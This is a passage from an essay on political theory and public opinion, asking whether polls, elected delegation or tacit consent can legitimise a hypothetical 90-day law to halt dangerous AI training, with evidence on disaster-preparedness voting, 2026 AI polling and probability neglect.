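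To form real opinions about events that have not happened, people must be able to connect their values to policies they know little about. The political scientist Paul Goren found in 2004 that, after correcting for measurement error, poorly informed Americans did this about as well as the best informed. Zaller objects that Goren's correction removed genuine ambivalence along with the error. He reanalysed two of Goren's tests, applying the same correction to everyone, and found that the link between values and policies was about 60% stronger among the best-informed third than among the least-informed third.

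Still, Zaller accepts part of Goren's point. Knowledge matters a great deal for linking unrelated issues, such as abortion and global warming, but less for linking a value to a closely related policy, such as individualism to opposition to food stamps. So an uninformed supporter of human control over AI could probably judge a proposal to let officials shut down a dangerous system, but would be much less able to judge a rule about how companies should count the computing power they use.

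People can also agree on a principle but disagree about what it permits. The political scientist John Mueller observed that polls before the Gulf War of 1991 could suggest that 28% of Americans were willing to initiate war, 38% to go to war, 46% to engage in combat and 65% to use military force. Nearly all Americans might have agreed that Iraq should leave Kuwait, but a president couldn't have decided from that agreement alone whether to order an invasion.

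### The 90-day law again

Suppose, as before, that 60% of respondents support a law allowing a 90-day halt to AI training, and that 25% switch sides when the pollster asks again. On Converse's model, only 35% of the public firmly supports the law. If everyone has an opinion and misreports it 14.6% of the time, true support is about 64%. This is higher than the poll result because supporters outnumber opponents, so more supporters mistakenly answer no than opponents mistakenly answer yes. The same two polls could therefore reflect a solid majority for the law or firm support from about a third of the public. The pollster would need two more rounds of interviews to tell which model is closer to the truth.

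Now suppose the pollster also asks whether humans should keep control of AI, and 80% say yes. If 70% of those people support the 90-day law, and 20% of everyone else does, total support is again 60%. Almost all the law's supporters hold the principle, which suggests their support has a real basis. But 24% of the public holds the principle and rejects the law. A minister who cited the 80% as consent to the law would be counting those people as supporters.

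Some of them may object to the law in principle. They might fear that a halt would let a less careful foreign developer take the lead, or that 90 days is too short to make a dangerous system safe. Others may dislike what they would have to give up. Nearly everyone will support human control if the question mentions no sacrifice, so such a question is a poor test of how much they would give up for it. The pollster would learn more by asking whether people would accept a halt that delayed new medicines by three months, before any AI system had harmed anyone.

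If most people still said yes, and said so again months later, a government could reasonably claim their advance consent to putting human control ahead of speed. Their answers would not show whether they preferred 90 days to 30, or a halt to a licensing system, so someone else would have to make those choices.

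## The case that elected delegation is enough

In a representative democracy, elected legislators choose between a 90-day halt and a 30-day one. Some people think a contingency plan needs no consent beyond that of the legislators. In their view, a lawfully adopted plan is legitimate whether or not the public noticed it, and a poll showing 60% support adds little to its authority.

### Trustees, rulers and records

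When Bristol elected Edmund Burke to Parliament in 1774, the city's other new member told voters that their instructions should bind their representatives. Burke disagreed in *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, saying that a representative should give great weight to his constituents' wishes but betrays them if he sacrifices his judgement to their opinion. He saw no sense in a system "in which the determination precedes the discussion", because lawmaking depends on argument and voters three hundred miles away had not heard the arguments.

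That description fits most polls about contingencies, but it also fits a law that triggers a halt automatically, because the legislature would have decided before anyone knew the facts of the emergency. A consistent follower of Burke would want representatives to look at the evidence again once an AI system had crossed the threshold.

Joseph Schumpeter's low opinion of voters' judgement helped to start the sceptical case, but he redefined democracy rather than dismissing it as a sham. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, he described it as a system in which politicians win the power to decide by competing for votes. In his view, voters choose rulers, not policies, and should leave political action to the winners until the next election. By this standard, someone who has never heard of the 90-day law has not failed as a citizen. Schumpeter even accepted that a democracy might suspend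 the competition for leadership in an emergency, but he thought that doing so without a time limit resulted in dictatorship.

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin examined what makes someone a representative. One view is that it is authorisation, meaning that voters first gave the person the right to act, and another is that it is accountability, meaning that the person must answer to voters afterwards. Pitkin thought both views incomplete because neither describes what a representative should do between elections. She argued that representatives should act in their constituents' interests, and that they owe an explanation if they keep going against their constituents' wishes.

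Bernard Manin put more weight on voters' judgment of what politicians have done. In *The Principles of Representative Government* (1997), he pointed out that voters can't legally hold politicians to their promises, but can judge their record at the next election. Politicians know this, so they have to consider that judgment when they make decisions. Judging politicians afterwards suits emergencies well, because no candidate can promise in detail how she will handle an event nobody has foreseen.

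Mansbridge (2003), in *Rethinking Representation*, calls a closely related practice "anticipatory" representation, in which legislators act on what they expect voters to think at the next election instead of on what they promised at the last one. The Democrats who backed the 2002 Iraq resolution because they feared voters' later anger were practicing it. A legislator might likewise support the 90-day law, reasoning that few voters care about it now but none would forgive her if a disaster came and the government had no power to act.

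Anticipatory representation does not meet the usual test of accountability, in which voters compare a politician's promises with her actions. Mansbridge proposes judging it by the quality of deliberation across the whole political system. This is a demanding standard for a contingency law. A legislator who relies on future approval has a reason to explain the law to voters, but just as much reason to mislead them about it.

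### Whether people want to be asked

Delegation would be easier to defend if most people were glad to be left out. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), Hibbing and Theiss-Morse argue that Americans dislike politics even in the best circumstances. They held eight focus groups in 1997, and Gallup ran a national survey for them in spring 1998.

*The Perils of Voice and The Desire for Stealth Democracy* (Theiss-Morse, 2002) reports that 86% of respondents wanted elected officials to "stop talking and just take action on important problems", although the Wilson Center's summary of the survey puts the figure at 80%. Sixty percent agreed that what people call compromise is really just selling out one's principles. In one focus group, a woman who had attended a city council meeting for a class said she no longer went because she didn't have to, it was cold out and *Wheel of Fortune* was on.

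Hibbing and Theiss-Morse use "stealth democracy" to mean a system in which unselfish officials understand ordinary people, make decisions quietly and would listen carefully if a citizen ever asked for something. Theiss-Morse thinks people want this partly because they overestimate how much they agree. In the survey, 80% believed Americans broadly agreed on the country's most important problem, but only 6.5% gave the most common answer, crime. People who think everyone shares their goals tend to see political debate as pointless bickering.

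A legislature that passed the 90-day law without fuss would be practising something like stealth democracy. But the survey offers little support for letting elected politicians decide. Respondents thought politicians were hopelessly self-serving, and nearly half said government would run better if successful business people or unelected experts made the decisions. Many of these people might be happy not to be consulted about the law, but they would not choose a legislature to write it.

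Neblo, Esterling and colleagues (2010), in *Who Wants To Deliberate*, replied that people avoid politics as it is, and that many would take part in something better. In 2008 they asked 404 Americans whether they would be more or less interested in getting involved if self-serving officials and special interests had less influence, and then asked the same question about more influence. Cleaner politics would make 62% of them more interested. Only 8% fitted the stealth theory, which holds that people take part reluctantly to keep corrupt politicians in check and would withdraw if politics improved. The other 30% gave the same answer to both questions.

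In a larger survey in 2006, Neblo and colleagues described a session in which citizens would discuss public issues, and 83% of respondents were at least somewhat interested in attending. The description varied randomly. Respondents were more interested if the session included their member of Congress or paid $25, but whether it would last an hour or a whole day made no detectable difference. That is a reason not to take the 83% literally. Neblo and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may not have vividly imagined what attending would involve, which is the usual problem with questions about hypothetical events.

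The researchers also sent real invitations. They asked people in 13 congressional districts whether they would join an online discussion of immigration with their own member of Congress, and 65% agreed in principle. Of those who agreed and then received an invitation for a particular date and time, 34% came. If everyone who agreed had received an invitation, about 22% of the people approached would presumably have come. This was a good turnout given that participants also had to complete four surveys and read background material, although the sample came from a panel of people who regularly answer surveys.

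People with stealth attitudes were more willing than others to accept the real invitation, although in the hypothetical survey the prospect of meeting a member of Congress had not made them any keener to take part. Neblo and colleagues suggest that the invitation persuaded these people that their member was one of the few who cared what voters thought. Answers about debate also depended on the wording of the question. While 66% agreed that officials should stop talking and act, 92% agreed that officials should discuss and debate things thoroughly before making major policy changes.

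These results count against the idea that people simply want politicians to leave them alone. They are compatible with delegation, since the members of Congress kept their votes and most of the people approached would have stayed away. They also suggest that a legislator who invited her constituents to discuss the 90-day law would hear from a sizeable minority, including some who normally avoid politics.

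### Blind deference

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, argues that some ways of handing over decisions are incompatible with self-government. She calls deference politically blind if people have no reason to expect the decision-maker to choose as they would have chosen after considering the relevant information. Her example in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020) is a voter who picks a representative by tossing a coin. Deferring freely doesn't solve the problem, and neither does a right to change one's mind. People who authorised a dictator to make every political decision wouldn't be living in a democracy just because they could revoke the arrangement later.

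Lafont does not object to delegation itself. A voter who knows nothing about measuring AI capability can still sensibly defer to a representative who shares her values. But few voters choose representatives for their views on a remote possibility. Someone who votes for a candidate because of his tax policy has reason to expect him to vote her way on taxes, but not on the 90-day law.

The best reply is that a voter's agreement with her party on familiar issues tells her something about unfamiliar ones. The sceptics' own evidence showed that most Americans who know their party's position on an issue agree with it. If new issues resemble old ones, someone who votes by party can expect to agree with her representatives more often than not. Lafont asks only for some reason to expect agreement, and accepts that the expectation may turn out to be mistaken. Asking for much more would be unrealistic.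 *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, another contribution to the debate about Lafont's work, raises the difficulty that modern societies divide labour and citizens often know little about politics.

A voter can also trust the procedure instead of the person. Lafont accepts an example from the philosopher Robert Goodin, in which a citizen defers to majority decisions because of a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives people their way most often. In a group of three where each member is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, each gets her way 75% of the time under majority rule, but only 62.5% of the time if a proposal needs everyone's agreement. The calculation assumes that everyone has the same chance of being in the majority, so it doesn't apply to people whose views nearly always lose.

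Both replies work less well for the 90-day law than for taxes. If parties have said nothing about capability thresholds, voters can only guess what their representatives will do. Representatives can fix this by explaining how they intend to vote and why. Lafont thinks they owe people an explanation anyway, because those who impose a law must justify it to everyone subject to it and take objections seriously, even if they are sure the objectors are wrong. A legislature can't do this if it hopes nobody will notice the law.

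### The sleeping passenger

A government might claim that citizens consented to the 90-day law by not objecting to it. In the seventeenth century, John Locke made the much broader claim that people tacitly consent to a government by owning land in its territory, lodging there or even travelling on its roads.

David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages isn't free to leave his country. Hume compared saying that the peasant consents to its government by staying to saying that a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, although others carried him aboard asleep and he would drown if he left. He also argued that nobody can consent tacitly unless he thinks the matter depends on his choice.

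Silence can sometimes be consent, however. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, imagines a company chairman who tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, then asks for objections. If nobody speaks, the members have agreed to come on Tuesday. Simmons sets five conditions for treating their silence this way:

1. They know that the situation calls for their consent.
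2. They have a reasonable period in which to object and know how to do it.
3. They know when that period ends.
4. They can object by reasonable and fairly easy means.
5. Objecting will not have extremely harmful consequences for them.

A chairman who told objectors to cut off an arm could not take silence as agreement.

Public silence about the 90-day law would probably fail the first condition, because most people wouldn't know there was anything to object to. Legislatures can do better, as in Switzerland, where opponents of a new law have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures and force a referendum. They did this before the 2013 vote on an epidemics law. But Simmons is concerned with what binds each individual, and on that view other people's silence can't bind someone who objected, however many stay silent.

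Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, tries to defend tacit consent by defining it as the absence of active dissent instead of as residence in a country. This definition is more promising for a law that people have argued about in public than for one they have never heard of, because nobody can dissent from a law without knowing that it exists.

Defenders of delegation would do better to admit that most citizens have not consented. Hume thought people should obey governments because society could not survive otherwise, not because they had promised to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of political authority treats consent as one of five accounts of what makes authority legitimate. On another account, a government gains legitimate authority by making people carry out duties they would have even without it. If AI companies already have a duty not to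 endanger the public, a law that made them stop dangerous training could be legitimate even if every company objected.

This argument answers the objection to tacit consent, but it would also justify an unelected government that kept order and made companies do their duty. Democrats who defend it therefore have to return to authorisation and accountability to explain why an elected legislature should write the 90-day law.

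### When nobody can undo the harm

Holding a government accountable afterwards is a poor safeguard against irreversible harm. If thousands of people die because it failed to use an emergency power, voters can remove it but cannot undo the deaths. If it imposes a needless halt, companies may collapse before the next election.

One reply is that the threat of punishment can prevent harm that punishment can't repair. A court can't undo a murder, but fear of prison may stop someone from committing one. Similarly, politicians who expect voters to judge them will probably take more care over an emergency. This prevents harm only if the politicians want to stay in office, voters can tell who made the decision, and more care leads to a better decision.

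Even then, losing office is the same penalty whether the harm is large or small. Suppose a minister thinks halting training would give her a 40% chance of losing the next election, because people would feel its drawbacks and never see the disaster it had prevented. If she lets training continue, she thinks there is a 10% chance of a disaster, after which she would certainly lose, and otherwise she would win. If she cares only about re-election, she will let training continue, whether the disaster would kill a hundred people or a million. Her fear of losing after a halt is plausible, because voters often fail to reward governments for preventing disasters.

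A better reply is that planning ahead gives voters time to respond. Suppose a country with elections every four years passes the 90-day law in 2027, and a system crosses the threshold in 2032. Voters will have had at least one chance to remove the legislators who supported the law before anyone used it, which they would not have if the government improvised a halt overnight. But they can use that chance only if they know about the law. By 2032, some of the legislators who wrote it may also have retired, and they and the minister who orders the halt can blame each other for the threshold and the order.

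A referendum can't bring back the dead either, so the objection doesn't apply only to delegation. Still, it shows that elections alone are not enough when a mistake would be irreversible. The other safeguards have to work before or during the emergency. For example, a court might hear challenges within days, or the legislature might have to confirm the halt. A temporary measure also leaves less to undo than a permanent one, although a foreign competitor might keep any lead it gained in the 90 days.

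### Legitimacy and compliance

People who defend delegation often claim both that the government has a right to enforce a plan that elected representatives have adopted and that people will comply with it because their representatives adopted it. The first is a claim about political morality and the second is a prediction, so evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

People may obey a government that has no right to rule them, or disobey a legitimate one. Simmons notes in *Political Obligation and Authority* that much obedience comes from fear of punishment, habit or attachment to a community. Lafont points out that even people's own sense that a decision was legitimate can't settle whether it was, because its legitimacy depends on the quality of the arguments.

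Giving people a say doesn't always make them more willing to accept a decision. Theiss-Morse describes a study by Tom Tyler and colleagues of an Illinois court that handled traffic offences and misdemeanours. People who felt they had been able to make their case were more willing to accept the judge's decision, even when they lost. But people generally think judges have nothing to gain from their rulings, and they rarely think that about politicians. In an experiment Theiss-Morse ran with Hibbing, people who told a self-interested decision-maker what they wanted were much more upset by the outcome than people who had no say. If that result carries over to politics, a government that consulted the public about a curfew and then ignored the answers might get less cooperation than one that never asked.

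Some measures also need far more public cooperation than others. A curfew works only if millions of people stay at home, since the police can't watch every street. A halt to training the largest AI systems mainly requires a few companies to stop training them in their data centres, and those companies' lawyers will know about the law even if hardly any voters do. Delegation might therefore be enough to secure compliance with the 90-day law but not with a quarantine, even if elected representatives had adopted both in the same way.

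### What delegation demands of the 90-day law

The answers to these objections add conditions to the original claim. Voters must have had a fair chance to notice the 90-day law, whether or not they did. The legislature should therefore debate it in public and publish the threshold, the powers the law gives the government and the reasons for both. If officials kept the threshold secret for security reasons, even an attentive voter couldn't tell what her representative had agreed to.

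The legislature should also record how each member voted. If it passes the law by an unrecorded show of hands, voters will have trouble working out whom to blame or thank.

The halt should end after 90 days unless the legislature votes to extend it, which would satisfy Schumpeter's condition that emergency rule must have a time limit. The law should also expire, perhaps after four years. Otherwise a government could use it in 2047 on the authority of legislators who had left office decades earlier. With elections every four years, each new legislature would have to decide whether to keep the law, and candidates would have a reason to say what they thought of it.

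Finally, the law should require two reviews. Within days of a halt, representatives should examine the test results and decide whether to continue the halt, which would meet Burke's objection to deciding before the discussion. An independent body should then report before the next election on whether the danger was real. Voters couldn't easily judge this, because they would see the costs and no disaster whether the halt had prevented one or had never been necessary.

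If the law met these conditions, a minister who used it could truthfully say that the public's elected representatives had authorised the halt, but not that the public had agreed to it. If 60% of people told pollsters they opposed the law, she could still order the halt, but by Pitkin's standard she and the legislators who gave her the power would owe those people an explanation.

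## How much attention the public gives to disasters before they happen

Voters can reward a good emergency plan or punish a bad one only if they notice it. *Up and Down with Ecology*, a 1972 essay by the economist Anthony Downs, gives reasons to doubt that they will. It describes an "issue-attention cycle" in five stages. In the first, a problem exists and may already alarm experts, but the public takes little interest. In the second, a dramatic event causes general alarm, along with confidence that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third, people realise how much money and sacrifice fixing it would take. In the fourth, they become discouraged or bored, and their interest shifts to a newer issue. In the last, the problem gets only brief bursts of attention, although the agencies and programmes that governments created during the alarm often survive.

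Most contingencies spend nearly all their time in the first stage or the last. In New Orleans, where levees failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005, public concern about flood protection took less than two years to fade. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) reports that in late 2006, 30% of residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection the top concern. Some of that drop must come from the change in the question, since an issue is more likely to be ranked in the top two than first, but the change is unlikely to explain all of it.

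Officials lose interest too. After Hurricane Betsy hit New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began a levee project that it expected to finish in 1978. It later moved the date to 1991, then to 2008, so the work was still incomplete when Katrina hit in 2005.

### Votes for relief, none for preparedness

Healy and Malhotra examined whether voters reward a president's party for disaster spending, and whether it matters if the money comes before or after the disaster. They started with the 3,141 US counties, dropped Alaska because it doesn't report election results by county, and matched presidential results from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. The spending covered relief, such as compensation for ruined crops and grants for clearing debris, and preparedness, such as flood control, training for firefighters and planning for earthquakes. They compared each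 county with itself over time, allowing for national swings, to see whether the president's party did better than usual in places that had received more money than usual.

An increase in disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the incumbent party's vote share, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending brought no detectable gain.

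Federal budgets followed the same pattern. Between 1985 and 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness. Relief spending rose from $5.00 per person in the three years before the 1988 election to $68.18 before the 2004 election. Over the same period, preparedness spending, excluding firefighting grants that were mostly a response to terrorism, fell from $1.41 to $0.53 per person.

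Healy and Malhotra's estimates suggest that preparedness does too much good for voters to be right to ignore it. In their data, 1% more preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Preparedness spending averaged $670 million over two cycles and damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so an extra $6.7 million would have prevented about $49.4 million in damage, or about $7.37 for each dollar spent. Because flood defences last longer than four years, Healy and Malhotra also added the savings from later cycles, counting each about a third less than the one before to allow for interest and wear. This raised the estimated savings to about $15 per dollar.

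The published margin of error for the $7.37 estimate implies that a dollar spent on preparedness could save anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 in one cycle. Healy and Malhotra also point out that $7.37 is an average, and that the next project would probably save less if governments had already done the most urgent ones. Even at the bottom of the range, though, each dollar spent saved more than a dollar within four years.

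### What people say when someone asks them

Healy and Malhotra studied votes and concluded that voters seem "interested only in the cure". But someone can vote without thinking about disaster prevention. Later researchers asked people directly.

In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparedness, a far larger share than the government did. By Bechtel and Mannino's count, federal authorities spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010. They still treat the 48% as a sign that voters are reluctant to invest for the long term.

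Bechtel and Mannino found no consistent relation between people's experience of disasters such as floods and tornadoes and how they divided the money. They measured experience in two ways, by asking respondents how disasters had affected their households in the past ten years and by looking up the damage and injuries recorded where they lived. Patience mattered more, as the most patient respondents gave preparedness about $2 million extra.

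Perhaps people who have suffered a disaster learn that disasters are bad without learning that preparation works. To test whether telling people that it works would change their minds, Bechtel and Mannino told a randomly chosen third of the sample that earlier investment could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. This raised the average amount for preparedness from about $44 million to just under $50 million. Ignorance was part of the explanation, but apparently not a large part, because people who had just read that preparation could prevent 93% of the damage still gave about half the money to relief.

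Another of their experiments reflects less well on the public. Respondents considered a local dam that would prevent $20 million of flood damage and would cost $2 million, $8 million or $14 million, depending on the version they saw. On a ten-point scale, support averaged about 6.8 for the cheapest dam and 6.3 for the most expensive. People liked the dam, but their support was only half a point lower when the price was seven times higher.

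Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, ran survey experiments with the public and state legislators. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, and information about past losses increased its support for preparedness, even without a forecast of future losses. On average, respondents who had seen their state's figures wanted it to spend about six times as much on both preparedness and relief. The legislators were also open to spending more on preparedness, but said they were less responsive to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief.

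In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short make the most thorough case that the public is not apathetic about preventing disasters. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In 2021, 69% said the government should prioritise prevention, and 20% said relief. Majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also chose prevention. People still favoured prevention after reading ten reasons to favour relief. Their support for prioritising it was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.80 among those who hadn't yet read the reasons.

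Gilens and colleagues tried to rule out that their questions had given people the idea of prevention. Before mentioning prevention or relief, they asked respondents to write down what came to mind about disaster spending. About 30% mentioned prevention and 33% mentioned relief. This is good evidence that many people already had the idea, but 70% did not mention prevention even when asked about disaster spending.

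The researchers then described governors running for re-election. When a governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention, the share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for him was 9.9 points higher than when he had not increased prevention spending. For relief spending, the difference was 1.5 points. Healy and Malhotra found the reverse in real elections.

Survey respondents don't have to pay the taxes they approve, so Gilens and colleagues also looked for real votes. They found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Legislatures had referred 11 of these to voters at general elections. Voters passed nine of the 11 (82%), compared with 75% of all such referrals in a similar period. With so few measures, that comparison is fragile. If one more had failed, the rate would have been 73%. Georgia Tech's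 *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* takes the referendums as proof that Americans vote for candidates who put prevention first, even though voters in those referendums were deciding on measures rather than candidates.

*Prevention or relief* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants did not support relief more than prevention. They preferred prevention when the people it would help had not cooperated with government policies.

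There is strong evidence that most Americans favour prevention in general, but this doesn't necessarily mean they support any particular measure. Gilens and colleagues note that support for specific steps can vary dramatically even for the same threat. All of this research is also about spending, such as paying for a levee, rather than restrictions on people's movement, such as a curfew.

### Why popular spending wins few votes

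Voters can prefer disaster prevention to relief and still reward relief more if far fewer of them hear about prevention. Suppose half the voters in a flooded county learn that the president sent relief, and this wins his party the votes of an extra 1.5% of them, the effect on "definite" votes in the governor experiment. The party gains 0.75 points. Now suppose that news of preparedness spending would win over 9.9% of those who heard it, but only one voter in a hundred does. The party gains about 0.1 points, which is less than a seventh of the gain from relief and which a researcher could easily miss among other changes in the vote.

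The percentages of the public who notice relief and preparedness are unknown, but relief probably has the larger audience because it arrives after a disaster that has been in the news for days. Preparedness may consist of a contract to raise a floodwall, and if the wall works, there is no disaster for the news to cover.

Voters have sometimes responded when governments have made preparation visible. In the late 1990s the Federal Emergency Management Agency ran Project Impact, which gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and brought local businesses and leaders into the planning. Between 1996 and 2000, under a Democratic president, the change in the Democratic vote share was 1.9 points more favourable in counties with the programme than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because those counties may have differed in other ways.

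A referendum brings a measure to every voter's attention. In 2006 Californians voted on $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, mostly to strengthen levees in the Central Valley. The measure won 64% of the vote statewide and 56% in fairly conservative Orange County, which would get little direct benefit. Experts had been calling the valley's levees a "ticking time bomb" since at least January 2005, but large-scale action, including the ballot measure, came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. Supporters mentioned the hurricane in their ballot argument.

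Some evidence doesn't fit this explanation. Healy and Malhotra found that even relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals. Clearing debris from the streets won the president's party no votes, although the work was easy to see. Perhaps people didn't know who had paid for it, whereas a farmer who gets a cheque knows who sent it. Or perhaps voters reward money they receive themselves, whatever they tell pollsters about preventing suffering. We can't tell from the spending data, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals. Healy and Malhotra also found no sign that voters rewarded especially large preparedness projects, which should have been easier to notice. But they had no measure of news coverage, and even an expensive project can get very little.

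Neglect of preparedness can also perpetuate itself. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief on the work by Anderson and colleagues, legislators typically assume that the public cares more about relief. A legislator who believes this has little reason to advertise her work on preparedness, so her constituents don't hear about it. They then don't reward her for it, which reinforces her belief.

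### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

Americans gave similar answers about AI in the autumn of 2026. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) compiles several polls from the weeks before the congressional elections of 3 November. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults in late September, 91% considered guardrails for AI important, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. When people were asked only about AI, almost nobody was indifferent, whatever they thought of pausing it altogether.

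AI scored much lower when people were asked about it alongside other issues. Between 8 and 12 October, the AP-NORC poll asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important in their vote. The economy came first with 85%, compared with 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care, 64% for the war with Iran, and 35% for AI.

A third of adults is a considerable share to express interest in a technology, but respondents could name several issues, and on average they named more than three of those five. The shares for AI and the cost of living add up to 119%, so at least 19% of adults must have named both. That is more than half of those who named AI, and many of them would presumably have dropped it if they had been allowed only one choice. A Reuters/Ipsos poll just before the election asked for a single top issue, and 48% of registered voters chose the cost of living (Lange, 2026,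 *Factbox-Nine things on US voters’ minds ahead of midterm elections*).

Gallup asked registered voters to rate how important each issue was to their vote, so they could rate several issues highly. The economy, health care and the Iran war lead the list in Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026). According to EconoTimes, 47% of voters in the Gallup poll called Iran "extremely important", and 30% said the same of the construction of data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on.

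The Gallup item shows that some of the attention to AI is about data centres, which are large buildings that use a lot of electricity. In the Quinnipiac poll, 72% of respondents opposed having one for AI in their community. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". A voter may care a great deal about AI because a data centre is being built nearby, and never have thought about what the government should do if a system became dangerous. The 35% in the AP-NORC poll is therefore closer to an upper limit on attention to AI emergencies than to an estimate of it.

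Senior congressional staff thought voters cared even less. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them to pick the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, and 93% picked cost of living while 6% picked AI and data centres. They may have been right, since few issues can make a top three. But a legislator whose advisers think this way is unlikely to use her campaign to explain a law about capability thresholds.

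Voters who did care about AI also had trouble voting on that basis. In a July survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy. A voter who agrees with neither party can't easily use her vote to reward good preparation for an AI emergency.

### Who would know about the 90-day law

People can know a law exists without considering the issue a priority. Most drivers know roughly what the speed limit is, though hardly any would name it among the issues most important to their vote. But drivers know the limit because they pass signs every day. The 90-day law would have no visible effect on anyone outside the AI industry until a system crossed the threshold, so people would have to learn about it from the news or from politicians.

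Suppose that half of the 35% who name AI among their most important issues have heard of the law, and that one in ten of everyone else has. Then 24% of the public knows it exists. If a poll describes the law and finds 60% support, and people who already knew about it support it at the same rate as everyone else, then only about 14% of the public both supports the law and knew of it before the poll. Based on the evidence about disaster prevention, many of the other 46% probably do sincerely like the idea, but they can't have consented to a law they had never heard of.

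AI companies, by contrast, will know about the law and could lobby to raise the threshold or shorten the halt. Gilens and colleagues suggest that politicians may underspend on prevention because they respond more to small, vocal groups than to their constituents as a whole. If legislators responded to AI companies in the same way, they could weaken the law several times before it was used, without most of its supporters noticing.

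## How fear and small probabilities shape what people approve

Someone can know about a measure, understand it and approve of it without having weighed it. Weighing a precaution means comparing its cost with the expected loss it would prevent, which is the harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a 90-day halt to AI training would cost $50 billion and would reliably prevent a $5 trillion disaster if one were coming. The halt breaks even if a system that crosses the threshold has a 1% chance of causing the disaster. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $500 billion, ten times the cost of the halt, but if it is 0.1%, the expected loss is only $5 billion, a tenth of the cost.

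Some people treat an unlikely disaster as impossible and would reject the halt even at a 10% chance of disaster, while others react as if the disaster were certain and would approve the halt even at a 0.1% chance.

Advance consent makes the probability of the triggering event less important. The 90-day law imposes very little burden if no system ever crosses the threshold, so a voter can support it without estimating how likely that is. She does need some idea of how likely a disaster would be once a system had crossed. Similarly, the value of a curfew after an attack depends on the chance of a second attack, not the first.

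### Risks too small to think about

Howard Kunreuther, an economist who studied disaster insurance, argued that people ignore a hazard if they think its probability is below their threshold of concern. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) describes an experiment by McClelland and colleagues that is consistent with his argument. People would pay little or nothing to insure against a loss that was unlikely enough, but much more than the expected loss once its probability rose above a certain level.

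In another study that Sunstein cites, 90% of people said they wouldn't wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Someone who makes 50,000 trips in her life has about a 1 in 80 chance of dying in one of them, but the risk of a single trip, one in four million, seems negligible.

One person may sensibly ignore a risk as small as 1 in 500,000, but it may be a mistake for a government to do so. If 200 million people face that risk, about 400 of them will be harmed.

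A recent disaster can push a risk over the threshold of concern. After an earthquake, the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply, then falls steadily as memories fade. Voters may neglect preparedness spending for the same reason. If so, support for an emergency law could go from almost nothing to a large majority without anyone learning anything new about how likely the emergency is.

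Even people who take a small risk seriously may not care how small it is. Kunreuther and colleagues found that people would pay about the same average insurance premium whether the risk was 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. Each participant saw only one figure, and a one-in-a-million risk is hard to value with nothing to compare it to. But comparisons don't always help much. In one study of serious injuries, people would pay only 20% more for a risk reduction that was three times as large.

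### A shock and a fine

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, argued that probability affects people's choices less when the outcome stirs their emotions. They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Other people imagined some chance of a $20 penalty. Sunstein gives the median answers:

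| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, then by expected loss, avoiding a 1% chance of one should be worth about 10 cents. People offered about $7, seventy times as much. They overpaid less to avoid a 1% chance of a $20 penalty, offering about five times the expected loss of 20 cents.

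Sunstein calls this insensitivity "probability neglect". Emotion may not fully explain it, because people can easily work out 1% of $20, but a shock has no obvious price to start from. The payments and shocks were also hypothetical.

In his own experiment, Sunstein tried to vary people's emotional response to a harm without changing the harm itself. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Raising the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000 increased the average payment from about $71 to $194, or 173%. When he described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, the same change in risk increased the average from about $133 to $241, or 81%. The difference between those percentage increases was not statistically significant, with only about twenty students in each group. It is clearer that even students who read the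 plain description would pay less than three times as much to avoid ten times the risk.

### Dread on the roads

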